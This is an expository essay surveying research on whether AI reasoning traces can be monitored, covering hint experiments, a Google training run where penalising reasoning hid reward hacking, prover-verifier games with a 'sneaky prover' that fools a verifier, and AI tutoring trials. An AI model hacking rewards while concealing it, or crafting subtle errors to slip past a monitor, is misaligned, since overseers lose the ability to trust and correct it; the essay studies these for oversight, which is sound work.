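A model can follow the professor's suggestion without writing anything down. Other tasks take more steps than it can manage internally, so it has to write down intermediate results and build on them, which puts at least some of the work in the trace. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a trace can therefore be useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete, and proposes thinking of it as a scratchpad rather than as the story of how the model reached its answer.

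Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot repeated the test in 2026 on 11 models from six families. Some hints stated the answer directly. Others gave it as a calculation, such as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C.

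All the models chose the wrong answers suggested by the simple hints more often than they did without hints, and they often didn't mention the hints. Depending on the model, they gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer when there was no hint. For the hidden hints, the largest difference was 5 points. When models did use a hidden hint, they worked through the calculation in the trace.

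This supports the argument, but Dhoot points out that the experiment can't distinguish between two possible reasons the models ignored the hidden hints. They may have been unable to decode the hints, or they may have been less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it.

Another way to test whether a model uses its trace is to put a mistake in it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, it had either ignored or corrected the mistake. A wrong answer usually meant that the model had followed the mistake.

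The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on questions about academic subjects, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others, so they also tested whether the type of change explained the difference. Difficulty was the main factor, since changing statements in the school problems led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while changing numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time.

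Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since traces became more useful on the tasks where training raised accuracy most. Jia and Mu are pessimistic about oversight, however. They conclude that on easy tasks the model ignores what it has written, and that on hard ones a mistake in the trace spreads to the answer before anyone can step in. Their conclusion about hard tasks seems too pessimistic when an overseer can read the trace before acting on the answer. An overseer who finds a mistaken step that the answer depends on has a good reason to reject the answer.

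The experiment also tests only whether the trace affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced each step. Jia and Mu distinguish the two. A model that wrote "36 + 59 = 95" in the middle of a long problem would depend on that line in later steps, even if it had added the numbers by the method Anthropic found.

The visible trace also seems to contribute little to the answer on some difficult tasks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a test in which models counted long lists of items. One model stopped its written count at 93, explained that it had no precise way to check, and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was correct. The paper concludes that the model had the total available without counting in the trace. But some companies show users only a summary of the trace, so the counting may sometimes be in a part that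 readers can't see.

Which tasks are difficult also depends on the model. In Dhoot's study, most models needed the trace to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Design changes may also make models need the trace less. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If models can do more of their work internally, overseers will find less of it in the trace. Developers would therefore have to repeat tests like Dhoot's for each new model.

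### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can also make a trace less faithful. During reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Researchers call this reward hacking. Young recounts a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models learned to exploit hints to earn the reward and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

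An accident at Google shows how a penalty can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from it.

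During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%. Yet signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number then rose in line with the signs in its solutions:

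| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned in the trace | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The much larger fall in hacking-related terms suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. An overseer who tracked only these terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it was growing.

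This can happen because the penalty lowers the score of an attempt whose trace discusses a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without discussing it, and training makes both more likely. If the shortcut also helps to earn the main reward, taking it without discussing it earns a higher score than not taking it.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

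MYCIN could not have failed this way, because deleting an embarrassing rule to keep it out of the explanations would also have stopped the program from using it.

### Training models to describe their own computations

If a model misdescribes its arithmetic because it learned from human explanations, training it on facts about itself might help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tried this, and the models learned to describe what an internal feature represents and what happens when someone alters the model's internal activity or removes part of the input.

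Researchers can remove part of the input to see whether it affected the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a question that includes a professor's opinion. The researchers delete the opinion, run the model again and get C, so they know the opinion changed the answer, whatever the model wrote about it. They can then train the model to predict results like this and test it on questions it hasn't seen. The model is rewarded for predictions that match what it does, so it gets no reward for an explanation that merely sounds human.

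The training worked, and models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. This bears on the privileged access hypothesis, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines as the idea that a model can use information about its internal workings that an outsider can't reliably get from its behaviour. The review treats the approach as a continuation of MYCIN's explanation system, although a language model has to learn to report on itself and its reports may be wrong.

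The evidence for privileged access is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports it. One model explained its own answer, models from other families explained the same answer, and a separate model used each explanation to predict what the first would do in other cases. Self-explanations improved the predictions more, even when the other explainers were stronger. Part of this advantage could come from a model having seen its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such traces, had an advantage too.

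*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no sign of privileged access. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about how changing a prompt would change a model's answer. Each learned from examples of its own behaviour and, separately, from examples of the other's. Training made the models much better at predicting their own behaviour, including on a new kind of prompt. But Llama learned to predict Qwen as well as Qwen learned to predict itself, and vice versa.

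*Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites an experiment by Song and colleagues on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models were no better at working out their own temperature than other models' temperatures. This suggests that some apparent self-knowledge is just general knowledge of how language models behave.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the outside model was given. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, it saw only inputs and outputs. In *Would this change your answer?*, it trained on the same examples as the model it was predicting, which may have been enough for it to catch up. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also trained its outside explainers, and they still did worse than models explaining themselves. It also found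 that explainers did better the more closely they resembled the model they were explaining. A model's advantage in explaining itself might therefore come partly from being the closest possible match, which wouldn't require any special ability to look inward.

An overseer may not need privileged access. If Llama can learn to predict that a professor's opinion would change Qwen's answer, the overseer can use Llama's prediction and compare it with Qwen's. For a single important decision, it would often be simpler to delete the professor's opinion and run Qwen again. Trained self-description would be most useful when there are too many possible influences to remove one at a time, because it could suggest which ones to test.

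### Making the explanation do the work

Another approach is to compute the answer from the model's explanation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, and a computer then runs the program to get the answer. For 36 + 59, the program would be a single line of arithmetic. The computer runs exactly what the overseer reads, so the program faithfully shows how the answer was reached once the question had been translated.

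The method works for problems that a model can express in code, but not for open-ended reasoning. It also doesn't explain why the model translated the question as it did. If the program were MYCIN's tetracycline rule, an overseer would know that the rule had produced the answer but would still have to look elsewhere for the reason behind the rule.

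## Measuring and training reasoning that weaker readers can check

Even a faithful explanation helps an overseer only if they can understand it. A trace might include every step that produced the answer and still be too terse, too long or too advanced for the overseer to check.

Most research on this problem uses weaker language models as the readers. These models cost little to run and retain nothing from one trial to the next, so researchers can test them on many versions of the same solution. Few of these studies have tested whether the results hold for people.

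### Transfer utility

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, proposed a measure called transfer utility. If a strong model's trace shows its work, a weak model that receives part of the trace should have a better chance of finishing the problem. They measure this as follows:

1. A strong model solves a problem, and the researchers keep the trace if the answer is correct.
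2. They cut the trace off after three sentences, after six, after nine and so on, up to the full trace.
3. They give each portion to a weak model, which continues the reasoning from there and answers.
4. They average the weak model's accuracy over the whole length of the trace.

If $a(x)$ is the weak model's accuracy after it has received $x$ percent of a trace, and the researchers measure it at $N$ points, then

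$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} a(x)$$

In an invented example, a weak model is tested after being given a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of a trace. With traces from one strong model, its accuracy is 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With traces from another, it is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9.

$$\frac{0.2+0.4+0.7+0.9}{4} = 0.55 \qquad \frac{0.2+0.2+0.2+0.9}{4} = 0.375$$

Both end at 0.9, so a test using only full traces would score them equally. But with the second model's traces, the weak model improved only when it saw the last quarter, perhaps because that is where the traces stated the answer.

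A trace that opens with the answer would score very well on this measure without showing any work. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which looks at when the weak model first gets each problem right. If these first successes are spread evenly along the traces, the score is 100%, and if they all come at the same point, it is zero. Suppose 70% of them come at the first of the four points and 10% at each of the others. The score is the entropy of this distribution, divided by the highest value it could have:

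$$\frac{-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1\ln 0.1)}{\ln 4} \approx 0.68$$

Transfer utility measures something closer to what a student needs than what an overseer does, because the weak model has to finish a solution rather than judge one. Even for a student the test is easy, since the weak model only has to solve the problem the trace is about. The score also comes from correct traces, so it doesn't measure whether the weak model would reject a wrong one.

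### Which models' traces helped weak readers

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 publicly downloadable models. The models worked on 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests (LSAT). The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models without special training in reasoning.

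More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came first in accuracy, with 81%, but eleventh in transfer utility. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the main exception, coming third in accuracy and first in transfer utility.

The table gives the MATH results for some of the models, with length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The last column leaves out every portion in which the trace had already stated the answer.

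| Model | Accuracy on MATH | Average trace length (tokens) | Rank in transfer utility | Rank without portions that state the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 11 | 12 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 3 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 593 | 9 | 9 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 2 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 4 | 2 |

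Kimi K2 Thinking owes much of its lead to stating answers early. With the answers removed, it falls to sixth place on MATH, ninth on the science questions and fourth on the logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence that a fairly accurate model can still write traces that help a weaker reader. It came fourth in overall accuracy, and it stays in second or third place on all three sets of problems when the answers are removed.

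Longer traces generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B used about a quarter as many tokens as Kimi K2 Thinking on MATH, so it had much less room to spell out its steps. But length doesn't account for the link with accuracy, because the correlation was still −0.37 after the researchers adjusted for length. The margin of error for the original figure is narrow, from −0.42 to −0.36, but they calculated it by resampling the traces, not the models. With only 12 models, a different selection could change the result considerably.

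A likely explanation is that strong models leave out steps they can do internally, as the practised algebra student leaves out 3x = 15. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that the most compressed traces they tested helped weaker models less than stronger ones, though the weaker models still did much better with these traces than without them.

Current training gives developers little reason to correct this. Roytburg and colleagues scored the traces with three reward models, which developers use to grade other models' answers during training. On problems that all 12 strong models had solved, the scores were almost unrelated to transfer utility.

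### Whether weak models can catch mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues also tested checking directly. They gave a weak model a problem and a full trace, and told it to reply YES if the reasoning was entirely correct and NO if it found a mistake. Some of the wrong traces were real failures on problems that most of the strong models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, made the others by inserting an error into a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer.

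The table shows the gap between the shares of right and wrong traces that Phi-3-Mini accepted, calculated from the published accuracy figures. A gap of zero would mean it accepted both equally often.

| Problems | Share Phi-3-Mini solves alone | Gap with inserted errors | Gap with real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21% | 73 points | 59 points |
| LSAT | 20% | 29 points | 66 points |
| GPQA | 27% | 14 points | 8 points |

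The MATH results are encouraging for oversight because Phi-3-Mini could usually tell a correct solution from a wrong one, even though it could solve only about a fifth of the problems alone. On the science questions, its judgement was almost useless. Its scores on real errors may also overstate how well it finds mistakes, because those errors come from harder problems and a monitor could do well just by noticing signs of difficulty. The monitor's ability also matters, since the smaller Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance on MATH traces with inserted errors.

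In mathematics, a strong model's transfer utility partly predicts whether a weak monitor can check its traces. The clearest link was with precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, the correlation between transfer utility and precision was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for real ones. The correlation was also positive for the other two monitors tested.

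Precision, however, mostly measures false alarms. An overseer worried about over-reliance needs to know recall, the share of wrong traces the monitor flags, because each missed trace means accepting a wrong answer. The recall results depended on the monitor. Phi-3-Mini's recall on MATH rose with transfer utility (correlations of 0.62 and 0.71), but Llama-3.2-1B's fell as transfer utility rose when the errors were inserted (−0.75).

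The differences in recall can be large. On MATH, Phi-3-Mini flagged 73% of Kimi K2 Thinking's real errors but only 35% of those made by GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate model. With inserted errors, the figures were much closer, at 88% and 77%, so much of the difference may come from the mistakes themselves. A very accurate model makes few easy mistakes, and the rest may be harder to spot however clearly it writes.

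On the logic puzzles with inserted errors, transfer utility predicted Phi-3-Mini's precision (0.82) but not its recall. On the science questions, it predicted nothing once the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest this is because a weak monitor can redo a step of arithmetic using only what is on the page, but can't confirm a chemistry fact that way. If the trace gives the wrong boiling point for a solvent and every later step follows from it, showing more steps won't help a reader who doesn't know the correct boiling point.

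These correlations are across about a dozen models, so they don't show that training a model for higher transfer utility would make its mistakes easier to catch.

### What a weak model takes from a trace

A weak model might benefit from a trace because it can continue the reasoning, or only because it can copy the answer. To separate these possibilities, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, divided each trace into ten parts and gave growing portions to weaker models, called receivers. The receiver had to answer at once in one version of the test and could continue reasoning first in the other.

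The difference was clearest on AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Cheng and colleagues looked for the first portion of the trace that led each receiver to the right answer. When receivers had to answer at once, the portion already stated the answer in 94.5% of these first successes. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before the trace stated the answer. The same trace can therefore provide either the answer itself or a partial solution to build on, depending on whether the reader can continue reasoning.

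Other tasks gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, receivers that had to answer at once often succeeded before the trace stated the answer, probably because they already knew some of the answers. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver fills in a grid of facts, such as who lives in which house and what they drink. Receivers that had to answer at once typically needed to see 83% of the grid's correct entries before they got the whole grid right, while those that could continue reasoning needed only 38%.

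Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 portions of AIME traces that had helped a receiver before the answer appeared. About half set out an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to divide the problem into cases. This is a form of what Clancey called strategic knowledge. The other half gave intermediate results. The split is approximate because a language model sorted the portions, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of the 50 cases they checked.

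With the full trace, receivers came very close to the accuracy of the model that wrote it, with an average difference of 0.2 percentage points on AIME. For an overseer, matching the stronger model's accuracy can be a sign that it checked nothing, because copying the model's answers would produce the same result. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that wrote traces, solved 70% of the AIME problems. A receiver that always copied its final answer would also score 70%, and it would accept all the wrong answers on the other 30%.

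Adding more weak readers doesn't necessarily solve this. Cheng and colleagues tried stopping a trace as soon as several receivers gave the same answer. With two receivers that had to answer at once, accuracy on AIME was 27 points lower than that of the stronger model that wrote the trace, because the receivers often agreed on a wrong answer. With four receivers that had to agree on two portions in a row, accuracy was about as high as the stronger model's, but the receivers had usually seen about three-quarters of the trace or more by the time they agreed.

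### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), building on a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. In the game, a much smaller model plays the verifier, which tries to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A helpful prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky prover tries to convince it with incorrect ones.

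The goal is for the solutions to be checkable, which the researchers define by two conditions:

- Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including any that a model of the same kind as the helpful prover could write to fool it.

In symbols, let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ to problem $x$ has the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v(x,z)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. If $h$ is the helpful prover, then for every problem $x$ and every prover $s$ of the same kind,

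$$c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(x,s(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,s(x)) = 0$$

Soundness is demanding because a verifier that catches every mistake a model makes by accident might still accept a wrong solution that another model designed to exploit its weaknesses. No real verifier can be perfect, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for a high acceptance rate for good solutions and tested the verifier against a limited set of attacks.

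They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round of training went as follows:

1. They trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, some from the starting model and some from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained one model to play both provers, with a prompt that told it which role to take.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

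The sneaky prover supplies the verifier with ever harder examples of wrong solutions. Without these examples, a prover can learn to exploit the verifier. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20% as it found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

The reward that worked best depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others written for the same problem in the same role. A solution with a below-average verifier score gets −1 whatever its answer. An above-average solution earns the amount by which it beats the average if its answer suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem:

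| Solution | Verifier's score relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier. An alternative reward that always put having the right kind of answer ahead of convincing the verifier worked less well. Under that alternative, the two provers quickly developed styles so different that a very small model could learn to tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier was then learning to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of its mistakes.

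As training went on, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky prover added up the rooms correctly and explained why they had to buy whole gallons, but wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25. It rounded this up to four gallons and concluded that each flatmate owes $100. The correct result is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. Every other step is sound, and a reader who doesn't redo the division will probably accept the answer.

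The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions became repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from one round to the next, and the solutions were again hard to read. The researchers say poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures.

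### How well people could judge the solutions

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier were easier for people to check. They hired 75 people, gave them 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It began to write longer solutions that solved each problem in several ways, and later in training many of them became unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the starting model. With the helpful prover from the game, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

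This is good evidence that a small model can sometimes stand in for a hurried human reader. But it covers only one kind of problem, and people given more than 45 seconds might have coped better with the messy solutions.

It also covers only solutions meant to be correct. Sneaky solutions were tested in an earlier pilot study with ten people, who became less accurate at judging them as the models' training went on. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this study may be flawed, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and could have learned or grown tired. If the decline was real, one plausible explanation is that the verifier trains on the sneaky prover's new tricks after every round, while the human judges had no such training. The human evidence for completeness is therefore much stronger than the evidence for soundness.

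### The accuracy cost of legibility

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved 80%. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how much better the overseer becomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an overseer reading the messy solutions accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. With legible solutions, the same overseer accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 problems:

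| Solutions | Right | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy (80% accurate) | 80 | 64 | 8 |
| Legible (60% accurate) | 60 | 54 | 4 |

The overseer gets ten fewer right answers and half as many wrong ones. That trade might be bad for homework help but could be very good for drug doses.

The 20-point gap is mainly of historical interest, because recent models solve such problems easily. GPT-OSS-120B got 96% of the much harder MATH problems right. We can't infer from the 2024 figures how much accuracy a model like that would lose by being trained to write legibly. Kirchner and colleagues also thought their own estimate might be too pessimistic, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Rough working that helped it find the answer could make the text less convincing.

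### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn its working into a clear justification. They also suggested this for safety, because training a model's reasoning to look good might teach the model to hide its intentions. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning later showed a version of this danger.

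Kim and Lee built such a system in 2026. They first trained a solver, based on the small model Llama-2-7b-chat, solely for correct answers to school mathematics problems. They then kept the solver fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. Like the prover in the earlier game, the translator plays two roles. It writes convincing solutions in both, but it keeps the solver's answer in the "faithful" role and gives a wrong answer in the sneaky one. The verifier, based on a smaller model, again learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

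Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. In the earlier game, the prover had to be correct on every problem. They require only that the verifier accept every correct solution. This makes sense for oversight, because a model that gets some problems wrong can still write solutions that a reader can check.

On 1,024 test problems, the trained solver got 57.0% right before translation and 56.9% after, so translation barely reduced accuracy. When Kim and Lee reran the older game with the same small models, its prover got 22.3% right.

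That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two jobs. The rerun differed from the original in several ways, and its loss was about 35 points, compared with 20 in 2024. Kim and Lee also point out that the older prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which might account for much of the loss. A fairer test would let that prover reason privately first.

It is also unsurprising that the translator kept the solver's accuracy, since its prompt specified which answer to end with. "Faithful" here means only that the two final answers match, which they did 99.8% of the time. The prompt also included an instruction to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward did not depend on whether the translator did so. A translation could therefore give a neat argument unrelated to how the solver reached its answer, as a reconstructive explanation can.

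This matters most when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems (about 440). The translator then has to end with a wrong answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that in such cases the faithful translator and the sneaky one both try to get a wrong answer past the verifier. The system's safety then depends on the verifier rejecting those answers, and the 56.9% figure doesn't show how often it accepted them.

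One of their published examples shows how hard the reader's job can be. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question is how many it lends in total. Before training, the faithful translator's solution was wordy but included the final step, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, its much shorter solution gave 42 for the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, then stated the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution had the same two steps but gave 126 as the answer.

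The two solutions thus show essentially the same working but reach different answers. Both omit the step that would show which is right, so the reader has to supply it. Anyone can do that for a problem about library books, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one the reader can't do. Kim and Lee saw the shorter translation as an improvement, but although it is easier to read, it is arguably harder to check.

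Kim and Lee ran no test with people. Such a test would have to include convincing wrong solutions as well as right ones.

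## What people learn from models that outperform them

Someone who has learned from a model's explanation should be able to use what they learned later, without the model. Researchers can therefore test for learning by taking the model away and setting a new problem. A score earned with the model's help can't replace this test, because a pupil who gets nine answers right with a chatbot open may have copied them rather than learned a method.

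*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions, given first alone and then with a language model. Alone, they got 55.5% right, and working with GPT-4o added an estimated 24 percentage points. The people who were weakest alone gained most, which shrank the gap between strong and weak solvers by about 59%. An examiner who saw only the assisted scores would therefore miss much of the difference in what people could do alone. Some people were also better than others at working with a model, and at least 38% of the variation in this skill could not be predicted from how well they solved problems alone.

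In a university course on mathematical proof, students given early access to an AI support system handed in better homework but did not score higher on the next exam, which everyone took without AI. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 75 randomly chosen students got early access, while 78 others had to wait. The early group averaged 69.95 on the exam and the others 71.52, a difference small enough to be chance.

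### Giving answers and giving hints

The best-known trial of this kind found that AI could leave pupils worse off. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved nearly a thousand high school mathematics pupils. They attended a large school in Turkey, and the trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

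Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model instructed to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. A control group had no AI. GPT Base raised practice grades by 48%, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% below the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group.

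Suppose the control group averaged 30 out of 100 both in practice and on the exam. The GPT Base group would then average about 44 in practice and 25 on the exam. The GPT Tutor group would average about 68 in practice and 30 on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would think GPT Tutor had more than doubled what pupils knew.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The trial doesn't quite show that hints solve this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that failing to detect harm from GPT Tutor suggests, but does not establish, that a better design prevents it. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld solutions and contained the teachers' own knowledge of how to help, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. Even with both, the pupils learned no more than those who had practised without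 AI.

Other studies have found similar harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and found that generative AI reduced both how long pupils studied and how much they learned. It also describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading but made them less persistent and less successful once the help was removed.

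### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Ordinary chatbots don't always have this effect. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates in spring 2025 up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, and about 70% of that group did. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. A week later they came back and took a ten-question test they hadn't been told about.

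| | Without AI access | With AI access | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 63.5% | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | 0.21 |

These gains are modest, about a third of a question on the first test and slightly more on the second. The evidence for the second gain is weaker (p = 0.068). Some of the first gain may come from cheating, since students with AI access were more likely to admit breaking the test rules. Excluding students who admitted it cuts that gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

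The students with AI access scored higher than the others but did not feel that they knew more. So here too, people's sense of how much they know is a poor substitute for a test.

How students used the AI seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of users mostly asked it to explain things, 9% had it write for them, and 27% did both. The students who had it write for them handed in better essays in the first session, but a week later, writing alone, they had lost that advantage. Students who used it for explanations kept a lead on the tests. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

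This probably explains part of the difference from the Turkish trial. A pupil with a list of exercises can finish faster by copying solutions. The undergraduates had a fixed amount of time and an unfamiliar subject, so asking for an explanation was often more useful. But the two groups also differed in age, subject and many other ways. Across 14 other studies that Contractor and Reyes collected, the average effect on test scores was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

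Systems built for teaching have done well in several trials:

- Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). After help from LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics. After help from human tutors alone, they solved 60.7%. Human tutors also took part in the LearnLM sessions, so the result is for people and a model working together.
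- In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, with 274 participants, people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. The difference between ChatGPT's help and help written by human tutors was not statistically significant.
- *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a physics trial by Kestin and colleagues, in which students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class built around active learning. The researchers measured the gains immediately, so they may not have lasted.
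- *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect.

In the empathy trial, the learner wrote the responses and the AI commented on them. This fits the earlier finding that students learn by explaining things to themselves. Learners lose the practice if the AI writes the response for them instead of criticising one they wrote.

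### Whether better solvers are better teachers

A model that is better at solving problems is not automatically better at teaching. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-4 and those that used the weaker ChatGPT-3.5. It suggests that the lessons rarely needed anything the older model couldn't do. For example, a model that already knows first-year statistics won't become a much better statistics tutor by learning graduate-level physics.

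*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim et al., 2025) tests models separately on solving school mathematics problems and on teaching. In the teaching test, each model reads a conversation in which a pupil has made a mistake and writes the teacher's next reply. A small judging model, trained to rate questions and hints above replies that give away the solution, then compares this reply with what a real teacher wrote. In a separate test, the judge rated an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84% of the time.

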